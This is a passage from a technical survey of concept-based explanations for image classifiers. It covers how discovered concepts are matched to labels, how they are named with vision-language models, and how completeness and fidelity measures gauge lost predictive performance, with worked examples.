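*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) describes a study in which people mark the concepts a model should stop using. Its two models have concepts built into their design, so they need no clustering, but the human task would be the same for clusters. Participants read instructions that explain spurious cues with the example of wolves and snow, and for one model they are also told to mark concepts that do not focus on the correct object. This makes the task easier than the railway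 one, because participants know bad concepts may be present. The rule is only a rough guide, since participants following it would mark the hands around a frog but could miss a watermark printed across the frog.

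## Comparing clusters with labelled concepts and naming them

Studies with participants are slow, and small changes to the task can change the result. If a dataset has labels for objects or attributes, a program can compare every cluster with those labels in minutes. The outcome depends on how the program measures agreement.

### Overlap with a labelled region

*Intersection over union* (IoU) measures how closely two regions coincide. It divides the number of pixels in both regions by the number in at least one:

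IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Suppose a cluster covers 60 pixels of a photograph, a labelled wheel covers 80, and 40 pixels belong to both. Together they cover 60 + 80 − 40 = 100 pixels, so the IoU is 40/100 = 0.4. The measure is fairly strict, since two regions of equal size must share two-thirds of their area to reach 0.5.

The same formula works for sets of images. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, imagine a neuron that responds only to pets and test it on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. If a cluster contains the dogs and the cat, four possible labels score as follows:

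| Label | Share of the cluster that fits the label | Share of the labelled images in the cluster | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a cluster of pets, the share of the cluster's images that fit the name can't distinguish "pet" from "animal", and the share of the name's labelled images that fall in the cluster can't distinguish "pet" from "dog". Only IoU is higher for "pet" than for both other names. When researchers show people the images in a cluster and ask whether a name fits, they measure only the first share, so they can accept names that are too broad.

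### NAVE's localisation test

Boubekki and colleagues used IoU to test whether the regions found by NAVE, their method for clustering feature vectors, match objects. They divided each photograph into five clusters, fitted a box to each connected region, and kept the box that had the highest IoU with a labelled object's box. They counted a photograph as a success if this IoU was above 0.5.

The table shows the percentage of successes on VOC07, the benchmark in which SpRAy found the source tag. The three networks are small vision transformers of the same design. One learned from ImageNet labels, one from unlabelled images using the DINO method, and one had random weights. The last column uses boxes drawn around the whole region instead of smaller boxes inside it.

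| Source of the regions | k = 5 | k = 3 | k = 5, outer boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with labels | 68.7 | 62.0 | 74.9 |
| Trained without labels | 62.7 | 58.6 | 74.3 |
| Untrained | 45.2 | 52.6 | 52.9 |
| SLIC superpixels | 43.1 | – | – |

The untrained network scores 45.2%, about the same as SLIC, which uses only colour and position. Random weights probably still give similar vectors to patches of similar colour, and a large object on a plain background is easy to separate by colour alone. DINO's 62.7% is therefore not strong evidence on its own that it learned to separate objects. The benefit of training is the gain over the untrained network, which is 17.5 points for DINO and 23.5 for the network trained with labels.

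These differences depend on k. Both trained networks did best with five clusters and the untrained one with three. If each network uses its best k, the differences shrink to 10.1 and 16.1 points.

Using the label to choose the best box raises all the scores. If each of five boxes independently had a 15% chance of matching an object, the chance that at least one matched would be 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%. An analyst without labels would not know which box to choose. The untrained network and SLIC get the same advantage, so comparing them with the trained networks is still informative. Comparing NAVE with dedicated localisation methods such as LOST (61.9%) and TokenCut (68.8%) is less fair because those methods pick a box without using the label, although Boubekki and colleagues consider NAVE's results on par with the state of the art.

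A low score does not necessarily mean the clusters are poor. A larger transformer trained with ImageNet labels scored 44.1%, slightly below the small untrained one. Boubekki and colleagues suggest that the larger model may divide objects into smaller concepts. A cluster that covers exactly the wheels of a car would fail this test, because the label is a box around the whole car. The test also clusters each photograph separately, so it cannot show whether a concept recurs across photographs.

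### Matching clusters to attributes

Many labels, such as "this bird has a yellow beak", describe a whole image. To match clusters to such attributes, researchers often use *ROC-AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a random image with the attribute scores higher on the cluster than a random image without it, counting ties as half. A perfect match gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

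If the score is simply 1 for members of a cluster and 0 for all other images, the formula becomes

AUC = ½(1 + t − f),

where t is the share of images with the attribute that are in the cluster, and f is the share of images without it that are in the cluster. Suppose 100 of 1,000 birds have a yellow beak, and a cluster contains 80 of them and 90 other birds. Then t is 0.8, f is 0.1 and the AUC is 0.85. That looks good, although more than half of the cluster's members don't have a yellow beak. The IoU is only 80/190, or 0.42.

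Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures for this kind of leniency. They took the correct labels for a neuron and either removed half of them at random or added the same number of wrong ones. A reliable measure should fall in both cases. IoU fell in both for more than 90% of the neurons. ROC-AUC often barely changed in one of them, and which one depended on whether the label was used to predict the neuron's activation or the activation to predict the label. The problem was worst for rare concepts, which matters because many clusters contain only a small part of a dataset.

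Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, used ROC-AUC to compare clustering with sparse autoencoders. They started with models trained to recognise broad concepts, such as "contains vegetables", and searched the models' internal vectors for narrower ones, such as "contains onions". They then trained a new model, a HiCEM, to predict the concepts they found.

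The labels for the narrower concepts, withheld until this step, were used for matching. Each cluster received the label with the highest ROC-AUC, and clusters with the same label were merged. For the autoencoders, each label went to the best-matching concept if the ROC-AUC was above 0.7. The table shows the average ROC-AUC of the new models on test images. The control had the same design but learned only the broad concepts.

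| Dataset | Narrower concepts | Clustering | Sparse autoencoder | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-ADD | Which digit is shown | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| SHAPES | Exact shape and colours | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| CUB (birds) | Colour of each body part | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| PseudoKitchens | Individual ingredients | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.75 |

Clustering and autoencoders gave similar results, except on the birds. The birds may be an exception because clusters are mutually exclusive, which suits a beak, which usually has one main colour, but not a kitchen, which can contain both onions and carrots. Clustering also had the advantage of combining vectors from two models built on different image encoders. The matching rules differed as well, so the two averages may cover different concepts.

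The control shows how much of each score comes from the model's design and the matching. It was not trained to recognise the narrower concepts, yet its best matches scored between 0.75 and 0.88. Hill and colleagues found the concepts in training images and computed the scores on test images, so chance matches should contribute little to the scores.

A rule that always picks the best label will name a cluster even when no label fits. If all the withheld labels are colours, a cluster of birds in flight will be named after whichever colour is slightly more common in it. The 0.7 threshold for autoencoders prevents this, but it also excludes concepts that match no label from the evaluation. The average therefore measures how good the matches are, but not what share of the discovered concepts match a label.

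### Names from a vision-language model

Most datasets have no labels for textures, object parts or backgrounds. Researchers can then look for names with CLIP, which turns both pictures and phrases into vectors and places a picture close to phrases that describe it. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, use it to name single neurons:

1. Take the 20 images that activate the neuron most, and crop each one to the area where the activation is strongest.
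2. Cluster the crops, because one neuron may respond to several things. The silhouette score sets the number of clusters.
3. Compare each cluster C with every phrase t in a fixed list, using the average similarity

   g(t, C) = (1/|C|) Σ cos(image vector of x, text vector of t),

   where the sum runs over the crops x in the cluster.
4. Keep the two phrases with the highest averages.
5. Generate new images from each phrase with a text-to-image model, and count how many activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of ordinary images do.

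A phrase's *activation rate* is the share of generated images that pass the last step. For one neuron in a ResNet-18, the candidate phrases from CLIP included "curly dense coat" and "small round beards". The first had an activation rate of 0.98 and the second 0.26, so the second is probably wrong even though it seemed to fit the neuron's top images.

On ResNet-50, the average activation rate was 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect, an earlier naming method without this check. However, Ji and colleagues discard all phrases with a below-average rate before computing the final average, which raises it whenever the rates differ. For the two phrases above, it would rise from 0.62 to 0.98. Without verification, their method averaged 73%, which is a fairer figure to compare with 58%. Verification helps find names to reject, but the 86% doesn't mean that 86% of the original names were right.

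### Testing names on new pictures

In *Towards a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues tested names for neurons on real photographs. They trained a network to recognise ten kinds of scene and named the neurons in a late layer, about 50 of which responded to at least one image. For each name, they downloaded up to 200 pictures from Google Images and confirmed the name if more than 80% of the pictures used for testing activated the neuron.

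CLIP-Dissect produced confirmed names for only eight neurons. Naming a neuron after its best match always yields a name, even when the match is poor. For one neuron, the best match from 20,000 common words was "mississauga", a city in Canada. Pictures found with this word activated the neuron 30% of the time, compared with 57% for pictures found with other names.

GPT-4 received lists of the objects in pictures that activated the neuron strongly and in pictures that did not. It did better, with 27 confirmed names. But many of its names were broad, such as "bathroom" and "street scene", and close to the classes the network was trained to recognise. Such names are easy to confirm and add little to what an analyst already knows. A third method, which used logical reasoning to search about two million Wikipedia categories, had 20 confirmed names.

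Even a confirmed name can be misleading. One neuron named "building" responded to 89% of the pictures of buildings, but also to 72% of the pictures found with other names. On a reserved set of pictures, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The name "crosswalk" was much more informative, since the corresponding figures were 89% and 29%. Researchers should therefore test names on pictures that don't show the concept as well as on pictures that do.

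Oikarinen and colleagues warn that tests using only images generated from a name favour names that are too narrow. If a neuron responds to all curly coats, pictures of black poodles will activate it too, so "black poodle" would pass the test. A correct name can also fail if the image generator draws the concept badly. When Ji and colleagues applied their method to a network trained on satellite images, the generated pictures looked quite unlike real aerial views, and the average activation rate was 75%, compared with 84% for a network trained on ordinary scenes.

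A language model can also check names directly. In *CFM* (2026), GPT-5 mini judged whether named concepts were present in photographs. For each photograph, it also judged ten random names from the same list, because names of common objects are often right by chance. Like NAVE's untrained network, the random names provide a baseline for how much success is possible without understanding the image. The names chosen by the CFM model beat this baseline by 42.8 percentage points.

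### Concepts missing from the list

A naming method can only return words from its list. Hill and colleagues also used a list of 20,000 common words to name concepts that sparse autoencoders had found in a model trained on ImageNet. Twenty participants agreed that a picture showed the named concept in 54.8% of cases, compared with 0.9% for random pictures. The names were wrong or unclear in the remaining cases, and some concepts may have had no suitable word on the list. For example, no single word describes hands holding a frog well.

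CLIP may also fail to pick the right word when it is on the list. *Open Ad-hoc Categorization with Contextualized Feature Learning* (2025) describes a method that uses CLIP to name clusters of images. It worked well for actions, locations, colours and shapes, for example naming a "cooking" cluster "preparing a meal". For mood, texture and number of objects, the names were often unrelated to the correct ones, such as "admiring" for "relaxed". The poor results for texture are a concern for concept discovery, because image classifiers often respond to textures such as stripes, fur and lemon peel.

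Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, choose the names first. They argue that names added afterwards can describe a neuron well without showing that the neuron affects the prediction. Their method, Language-Anchored Decomposition, uses a language model to generate 25 short phrases per class, such as "maple neck" and "tuning pegs" for an electric guitar. It then draws a small red circle at each position of a photograph in turn and uses CLIP to measure how well the marked photograph fits each phrase.

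These similarities become the weights U in the factorisation A ≈ UVᵀ. The method keeps U fixed and calculates only the concept vectors V, so every vector has a name from the start. For a new photograph, it keeps V fixed and calculates the weights from the classifier's activations. In the guitar example, "maple neck" marked the neck in several photographs, while the leading concept from FACE marked a different part each time.

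The phrases influence which concepts the method finds, since replacing the fixed weights with learned ones made the concepts less faithful to the predictions. But this comparison doesn't test whether the names are correct. One could test that by repeating the procedure with phrases from an unrelated class and seeing how much worse the results are.

As with OCCAM, a cue that the language model doesn't list, such as a source tag, is hard to find. If the classifier relies on the tag, the calculation either leaves this evidence in the reconstruction error or assigns it to a listed phrase that often occurs with the tag. The explanation could then name a harmless concept instead of the spurious cue.

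### Names describe images, not reasons

CLIP receives the pictures in a cluster but no information about why the classifier treats them alike. For the cluster of people holding fish that Bäuerle and colleagues found, it might output "fish" or "fisherman". Both would describe the pictures correctly even if the classifier responded mainly to the hands. Cropping to the most active area, as Ji and colleagues do, narrows the choice, but one crop can easily contain both fingers and scales. A better test is to run the classifier on pictures of hands without fish and fish without hands, and check which produce activations close to the cluster's centroid.

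That would establish what activates the concept, but not whether the concept affects the prediction. Ji and colleagues tested for such an effect by switching off a few neurons. One neuron in ResNet-50 responded mainly to cats' eyes, and switching it off reduced the network's accuracy mostly for kinds of cat.

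## How much predictive performance is lost

Concepts that are easy to name can still leave out much of what a classifier uses. To measure how much is lost, researchers make predictions from the concepts alone and compare them with the original network's.

Three quantities are easy to confuse here. *Accuracy* is the share of images for which the prediction made through the concepts matches the true label. *Fidelity* compares that prediction with the original network's answer, whether or not the answer was right. *Completeness* goes back to the true labels, but it subtracts what guessing would achieve and expresses the rest as a share of the network's own above-chance accuracy:

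completeness = (A_concepts − A_chance) / (A_model − A_chance).

Suppose a network sorts pictures into ten equally common classes and is right 90% of the time, while guessing would be right 10% of the time. If predictions made through clusters are right 74% of the time, completeness is (74 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 0.8. The chance level matters most when there are few classes. With two equally common classes, guessing would be right half the time, and the same accuracies would give a completeness of 0.6.

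These numbers don't determine fidelity. On 100 pictures, the clusters and the network could agree on as few as 64, if the clusters correctly classify all ten pictures the network gets wrong, or as many as 84, if they make the same ten mistakes. An analyst who wants to use the clusters as a classifier needs accuracy, but one who wants to understand the network's mistakes needs fidelity, because clusters that classify a picture correctly can't explain why the network got it wrong.

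### Fidelity in ICE

ICE rebuilds a layer's activations from the concepts and passes them through the rest of the network, so any reconstruction error can change the prediction. Zhang and colleagues measured the change in two ways. Let F(x) be the original prediction for image x and F̂(x) the prediction from the rebuilt activations. For labels, they used

fidelity = (number of images with F̂(x) = F(x)) / (number of images),

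and for class scores, they used the relative error

Σ |F(x) − F̂(x)| / (Σ |F(x)| + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two images have scores of 10 and 20 and the rebuilt scores are 8 and 23, the relative error is 5/30, or about 0.17. The predicted labels may well stay the same, so the two measures can give different impressions of the same explanation.

The experiment used two ResNet-50 networks. One classified ImageNet photographs with 76.2% accuracy, and the other classified the 200 bird species in the CUB dataset with 84.2% accuracy. For every class in both datasets, Zhang and colleagues extracted concepts from the last stage of the network with NMF, PCA and k-means, using only training images of that class. They varied the number of concepts from 5 to 50 in steps of five and tested the results on new images.

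PCA had the best fidelity on both measures. NMF came close, but the gap widened as the number of concepts grew. K-means did worst. All three methods improved with more concepts.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the rebuilt networks as classifiers. Using NMF or PCA with 30 or more concepts per class lowered accuracy by 2% to 5%. If these are percentage points, ImageNet accuracy fell to between about 71% and 74%. The paper reports the k-means results only as a curve, so the 2% to 5% figure does not cover clustering. Zhang and colleagues suggest that where exact explanations matter, one could replace the network's final layers with the rebuilt version. The explanation would then match the classifier perfectly, but the classifier would be less accurate.

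These losses might look larger if the test had not limited each image to five candidate classes, presumably the five that the original network scored highest. Picking one of the five at random would match the network's answer 20% of the time, compared with 0.1% when picking from all 1,000 classes. The restriction also hides one kind of error. Zebra concepts come only from pictures of zebras, so they may rebuild a picture of a bus badly and distort its zebra score, but this cannot affect the result unless "zebra" is among the five candidates.

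### Completeness

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the completeness score because a list of concepts with high TCAV scores may still be far from enough to account for the predictions. They compute the accuracy through the concepts as follows:

1. At each position, take the dot product of the activation with every concept vector. Set small values to zero and scale the resulting list of numbers to length 1.
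2. Pass the lists through a decoder, a small neural network with 500 hidden units, which turns them back into activations.
3. Pass these activations through the rest of the original network, which stays unchanged.
4. Train the decoder to make the final predictions as accurate as possible.

With g for the rest of the network, d for the decoder and v(x) for the concept scores of image x, this gives

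A_concepts = max over d of P(y = the class with the highest score in g(d(v(x)))),

where y is the true label. Keeping g means that the result still depends on the network under study. In practice, training finds a good decoder but not necessarily the best one, so the computed score can be too low.

An artificial example shows why concepts need to be scored together. Suppose a network outputs "yes" when an odd number of its m concepts are present, and each is present half the time, independently of the others. Someone who knows all m concepts can predict every output, so completeness is 1, but someone missing even one can do no better than guess, so completeness drops to 0. TCAV could miss all of the concepts, because whether adding one changes the output to "yes" or "no" depends on which others are present.

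Yeh and colleagues also devised a method that searches for complete concepts directly. It trains the concept vectors together with the decoder, while pulling each vector towards the image patches most similar to it and pushing the vectors apart. They first tried it on artificial pictures containing up to 15 kinds of shape, of which only five affected the labels. Each method proposed five concepts, and eight people per method named the shape that the example patches had in common. The table shows how many of the five relevant shapes they recovered on average:

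| Method | Relevant shapes recovered |
|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | 5.0 |
| PCA | 3.9 |
| k-means | 3.8 |
| ACE, with square patches | 3.0 |
| ACE, with superpixels | 2.8 |

Some of the other methods returned the same shape twice, and k-means returned a concept unrelated to the five relevant shapes, much like ACE's cluster of asphalt.

The researchers applied their method to an Inception-V3 network that classifies photographs of 50 kinds of animal with 90% accuracy. They trained 70 concept vectors and kept 53 after removing near-duplicates. Their method had the highest completeness of all those tested, staying above 0.9 over a wide range of settings. Random guessing is right about 2% of the time, so a completeness of 0.9 corresponds to an accuracy of about 81%. One concept shared by squirrels, rabbits and bobcats was grass, which may be a spurious cue, but a complete set of concepts should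 include such cues if the network relies on them.

The comparison favours their method because that method, unlike k-means, optimises the quantity being scored. It still shows that clusters of similar activations may not contain enough information to reproduce the network's predictions.

Yeh and colleagues use Shapley values, from game theory, to divide the credit among the concepts. Each concept gets the average amount it adds to completeness over all possible orders of adding the concepts. If either of two concepts alone gives a completeness of 0.6 and both together give 0.8, each adds 0.6 when it comes first and 0.2 when it comes second, so each gets 0.4. The values should add up to the completeness of the whole set. In a test on film reviews, four concepts had a completeness of 0.97, but their published values add up to 0.90, perhaps because the researchers estimated the values by regression.

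*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) suggests that users should label more potentially relevant concepts when the completeness score is low. *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models* (2023) plots the score as it adds the most significant concepts step by step, which shows how many concepts are needed before the score levels off.

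### True labels or the network's answers

Completeness uses true labels even though it is meant to explain the network. In *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024) argue for using the network's own predictions instead. For example, an analyst who wants to know how an applicant's profession affects a model's loan decisions doesn't need to know whether the applicant later repaid the loan. Their version combines the ideas of completeness and fidelity.

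Feng and colleagues also show that the simplest case needs no learned decoder. Suppose there is one concept, either present or absent, and the network answers only "zebra" or "not zebra". The best decoder gives the network's more common answer among pictures with the concept, and its more common answer among those without. Its agreement with the network is therefore

S = q · max(p₁, 1 − p₁) + (1 − q) · max(p₀, 1 − p₀),

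where q is the share of pictures with the concept, and p₁ and p₀ are the shares of "zebra" answers with and without it. If 40% of pictures contain stripes, and the network answers "zebra" for 90% of these and 10% of the others, S is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.9.

A poor choice of chance level can also inflate completeness. Suppose the network answers "zebra" for only 1% of pictures, whether or not the concept is present. The concept is then useless, but S is 0.99, because always answering "not zebra" is nearly always right. With a chance level of 50%, completeness would be (0.99 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.98. The right chance level is 99%, which gives a completeness of zero. For datasets with very unequal classes, the chance level should be the accuracy of always giving the most common answer.

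Some papers use "completeness" for other quantities. *CBM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models with concepts built into their design, uses "output completeness" for how the predictions change as concepts are removed or inserted one by one. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, measure the error that remains when the best possible function predicts the network's outputs from the concepts. Neither measure is comparable with the 0.97 that Yeh and colleagues report.

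### Can a decoder rescue poor concepts?

A learned decoder can make meaningless concepts look complete. The two-channel activation (4, 2) from the factorisation example has dot products of 14 and 8 with two arbitrary concept vectors, (3, 1) and (1, 2). A decoder can solve 3a + b = 14 and a + 2b = 8 to recover a = 4 and b = 2 exactly. Any two vectors that point along different lines would also preserve every prediction, even if they represent nothing a person could recognise. Real layers have far more channels than an explanation has concepts, so the recovery is seldom exact, but a few hundred random directions can still carry a lot of information.

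Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, tested how much this matters. They used a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into the roughly 100 classes of the Caltech-101 dataset, and gave each class a single concept vector. In the "perfect" version, the vector was the direction of the network's own weights for that class. In the random version, they drew the vector and its importance at random. They then computed how often the predictions made through the concepts matched the network's top class:

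| How the concepts become a prediction | Learned parameters | Perfect concepts | Random concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned decoder, then the original last layer | about 1 million | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| Fixed reconstruction, as in ICE, then the original last layer | none | 100% | 3.3% |
| Weighted sum of the concept scores | none | 100% | 1.3% |

The 97.6% supports the objection, since random vectors reproduced nearly all of the network's choices. But the 9.0% also points to a training failure, because a decoder exists that reproduces every class score exactly from the perfect concepts. Trained with a different loss, the decoder matched the network only about 6% of the time with either set of concepts. The experiment shows that a learned decoder can overrate or underrate a set of concepts, but not that random vectors would usually do as well as they did here.

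Yeh and colleagues made two comparisons that partly answer the objection. They scored concepts from k-means, PCA and ACE alongside their own, and they ran their method without the part that optimises completeness. That version scored much lower, so the decoder did not make every set of vectors look complete. The most direct control would be to train a decoder in the same way on as many random vectors as there are discovered concepts. If the random vectors reached a completeness of 0.7 and the clusters reached 0.8, most of the score would come from the decoder.

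Another option is to leave out the decoder, as Zhang and colleagues do. Their fidelity measure requires no training once the concepts are fixed, so a powerful decoder cannot compensate for poor concepts. But the measure may underestimate how much information the concepts contain.

Kůr and colleagues measured how large that underestimate is. They extracted 5, 25 or 50 concepts from a ResNet-50 with k-means, PCA, NMF and two kinds of autoencoder. They then predicted the network's class scores from the concepts, either by rebuilding the activations and applying the original last layer or by training a new function. The new function's error was at most about 9% lower. For k-means, it was at most about 2% lower in the last stage and no lower in the layer after averaging.

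For ordinary cluster labels, this happens because the score of a centroid is the average score of the cluster's members when the last part of the network is linear. The average has the smallest squared error of any single number, so a decoder that knows only the cluster label cannot improve on it for the data used in the clustering. Kůr and colleagues got much the same result with graded memberships. Their experiment shared at most 50 concepts among 1,000 classes, so a decoder might recover more with a larger set.

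### Matching the top class is not enough

The top class can also stay the same while the rest of the prediction changes a great deal. Kumar and Ahuja therefore propose a measure called SURF, which compares the scores for all classes. It predicts the score of class i as a plain weighted sum,

ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ sᵢₖ,

where sᵢₖ is how strongly concept k of class i is present in the image and αᵢₖ is the importance that the method assigns to it. Their reasoning is that a person who reads an explanation can add up a few contributions but cannot run a decoder in their head.

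SURF then turns the scores into probabilities and computes how much probability is in the wrong place:

½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂ᵢ|.

If the network gives "horse" 0.9 and "cow" 0.1, while the concepts give 0.6 and 0.4, the top class is the same but 0.3 of the probability is in the wrong place. Kumar and Ahuja applied the measure to the same Caltech-101 network, with five concepts per class:

| Method | Same top class | Probability in the wrong place |
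|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.20 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.38 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.43 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.63 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.88 |
| Yeh and colleagues | 6.3% | 0.88 |

ICE almost always chose the right class, but on average it misplaced well over half of the probability. Kumar and Ahuja attribute this partly to extracting concepts from one class at a time. A method that uses zebra concepts to score a picture of a bus is working with a picture unlike any it was fitted to. The five-candidate rule in the ICE experiment can hide this kind of error. The error may also explain why ICE gained little or even got worse with more concepts under SURF, although it improved steadily in Zhang and colleagues' own test.

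SURF does not treat all the methods equally. It uses each importance value as a multiplier, which suits MCD and ICE because their values come from the class weights. CRAFT's Sobol indices don't indicate the direction of an effect and weren't designed to be summed this way. The method of Yeh and colleagues is tested without the decoder it relies on. A low score can therefore mean that the importance values don't work as weights, even if the concepts contain enough information. The benchmark also leaves out ACE and plain k-means, so it doesn't directly measure how much predictive performance clustering loses.

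### Removing and adding concepts

ACE has no method for turning its clusters back into a prediction, so Ghorbani and colleagues tested it by removing concepts from images and adding them back. They took 1,000 ImageNet validation photographs from the 100 classes they had studied, cut them into segments, and assigned each segment to the concept with the most similar examples. Then they removed the concepts from the photographs one at a time, starting with the most important, and recorded how often the network was still right. In a second test, they started without any concepts and added them in the same order.

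With the five most important concepts, the network reached about 80% of its original accuracy. Removing those five made it misclassify more than 80% of the photographs it had got right. For comparison, the researchers also plotted the results for random and reverse order.

These numbers don't directly measure how much the concepts preserve, because the network received real pieces of each photograph, with all their detail. Replacing the pieces with their cluster centroids would probably have reduced performance more. The removals also left grey areas, which can shift predictions by themselves, as in Jain and colleagues' tests. Comparing with concepts removed in random order controls for some of this effect, but not if the important concepts also cover more of the picture.

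A similar test of sufficiency uses images pasted together from each class's four most important concepts. The paper gives the chance level for this test as 0.001%, but with 1,000 classes it should be 0.1%. The results are still far above chance.

Grobrügge and colleagues compared HU-MCD with ACE and MCD by repeating the removal and addition tests on 50 validation photographs from each of ten ImageNet classes. To allow for concepts of different sizes, they plotted accuracy against the share of pixels hidden. They ranked the HU-MCD and MCD concepts separately for each photograph, but ranked the ACE concepts by TCAV scores, which are the same for every photograph of a class. A good ranking should make accuracy fall quickly when concepts are removed and rise quickly when they are added.

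HU-MCD did best in both tests, although its lead over MCD was smaller in the test that added concepts. In that test, ACE's accuracy was close to guessing, compared with 80% in the original study, even though both teams added ACE's concepts in order of importance. The two studies used different networks, classes and ways of selecting concepts, so it is hard to say which describes ACE better. Grobrügge and colleagues also tested only concepts that appeared in at least 75% of the images, which can exclude a source tag found in a fifth of them.

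Kumar and Ahuja reject such tests altogether. They argue that nobody knows how to remove one concept without disturbing others, and that the altered images may be too unlike real ones for the network's response to mean much. HU-MCD's layer masking reduces the second problem, but the tests still measure how well the method ranks its concepts, not how much of the prediction the concepts recover.

Which method performs better can depend on the test. Under SURF, HU-MCD was closer to the network than MCD when each had few concepts, but MCD was closer when they had more.

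## Why performance is lost and how to lose less

k-means describes every member of a cluster by the same centroid, so the differences between members disappear. When the rest of the network is linear, the centroid's score is the average of the members' scores. Suppose a cluster of wheels contains four patches with scores of 1, 2, 6 and 7 for "truck". After the replacement, each has a score of 4, and the average squared error is 6.5. Splitting the cluster into {1, 2} and {6, 7} reduces the error to 0.25. In a linear network, splitting a cluster can never raise this error on the data the clusters came from, which is one reason why more clusters usually preserve predictions better.

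Patches that mix patterns cause a second kind of loss. A patch that shows both a tyre and asphalt has to go into one cluster, so the evidence from the other pattern is lost. In the earlier two-channel example, this raised the score from 2 to 4.

k-means can lose rare patterns because its squared error counts all feature vectors equally. A source tag that covers one of 49 positions in a fifth of the images accounts for only 0.4% of the vectors. k-means can put those vectors in a cluster for another pattern with little increase in the error, even if the classifier depends on the tag. ACE loses more because it drops small clusters and keeps only the 40 segments nearest each centroid.

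A list of clusters also leaves out how the parts of a picture are arranged. In the last stage of ResNet-50 this omission has little effect on performance, because the network averages over all positions before it computes the scores. The arrangement matters more in earlier layers, because the detectors after them still compare neighbouring positions, so a wheel under a car can have a different effect from a wheel beside it. *A Peek Into the Reasoning of Neural Networks* (2021) addresses this by training a graph network to reproduce the classifier's decisions from concepts and the structural relationships between them.

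### From reconstruction error to a changed score

How much these losses matter depends on what the later layers do with them. Let a be the original activation, â the rebuilt one, and e = a − â the reconstruction error. A linear last layer computes the score w · a + b, so the replacement changes the score by

(w · a + b) − (w · â + b) = w · e.

This dot product equals ‖w‖ ‖e‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between w and e. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so

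|change in score| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖e‖.

For w = (1, −1) and e = (1, −1), both lengths are √2 and the bound is 2. The actual change is 1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 2, so the bound is exact, as it always is when the error e points along w. For e = (1, 1), the bound is still 2, but the change is 0.

The label changes only if the error closes the gap between two classes. If "horse" leads "cow" by a margin m, an error shorter than m / ‖w_horse − w_cow‖ cannot reverse their order. With a margin of 3 and a weight difference of length 2, any error shorter than 1.5 leaves "horse" ahead. But *FACE* points out that large weights can turn a tiny error into a large change in the predicted probabilities, so a small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the prediction is preserved unless the weights are known.

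### The general bound

Kůr and colleagues extend the argument to networks whose remaining layers, g, are not linear. They assume that g is *Lipschitz*, meaning that there is a fixed number L with

‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ L ‖z − z′‖

for any two activations z and z′. Then

incompleteness ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error.

All three are root mean squared errors over the same distribution of images. The fidelity error compares the original class scores with those from the rebuilt activations. The first inequality holds because incompleteness is the error of the best possible predictor of the scores from the concepts, and rebuilding the activations and applying g is one such predictor. The second follows from applying the Lipschitz condition to each image and averaging the squares.

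For a single class and a linear last layer, L is ‖w‖, and the result reduces to the bound above. For several layers, one can multiply the layers' constants, but the product is often far larger than necessary. Three layers that can each double an error give L = 8, even if no real error doubles in all three.

Kůr and colleagues checked the bound on ResNet-50 with five methods, including k-means. The true fidelity error was about a quarter of the bound when they rebuilt the activations just before the final layer, and about a tenth when they rebuilt those from the last stage. Most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that hardly affect the scores. In the last stage, errors at different positions also partly cancelled when the network averaged them.

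These ratios hardly varied with the method or the number of concepts, so in this network a method that halved the reconstruction error would roughly halve the error in the scores. This relationship is useful for choosing between methods that ignore the predictions, as all five did, but it may not hold for a method such as FACE that takes them into account.

The theorem limits only the average error, so the scores for a few images, such as those with a source tag, may still change a lot. It also applies to scores, not to the share of labels that stay the same. A large reconstruction error doesn't prove that the predictions have changed.

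The theorem also doesn't require the concepts to mean anything. An explanation that copies all 2,048 channels has no reconstruction error, so it satisfies the theorem. The same is true of MCD if its remainder counts as a concept. Kůr and colleagues state that the meaning of the concepts has to be evaluated separately.

### FACE: penalising changed predictions

FACE changes what the factorisation tries to preserve. It looks for non-negative U and V that minimise

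½‖A − UVᵀ‖² + λ KL(p ‖ q),

where p holds the class probabilities computed from the original activations and q those computed from the rebuilt ones. The first term is the ordinary NMF objective. The second is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ),

which is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the network gives "horse" 0.9 and "cow" 0.1, and the concepts give 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.9 ln 1.5 + 0.1 ln 0.25 ≈ 0.23. The top class is unchanged, but the penalty still registers the lost confidence. A theorem called Pinsker's inequality guarantees that the absolute differences in probability add up to at most √(2 KL), here 0.67. Their actual sum is 0.6.

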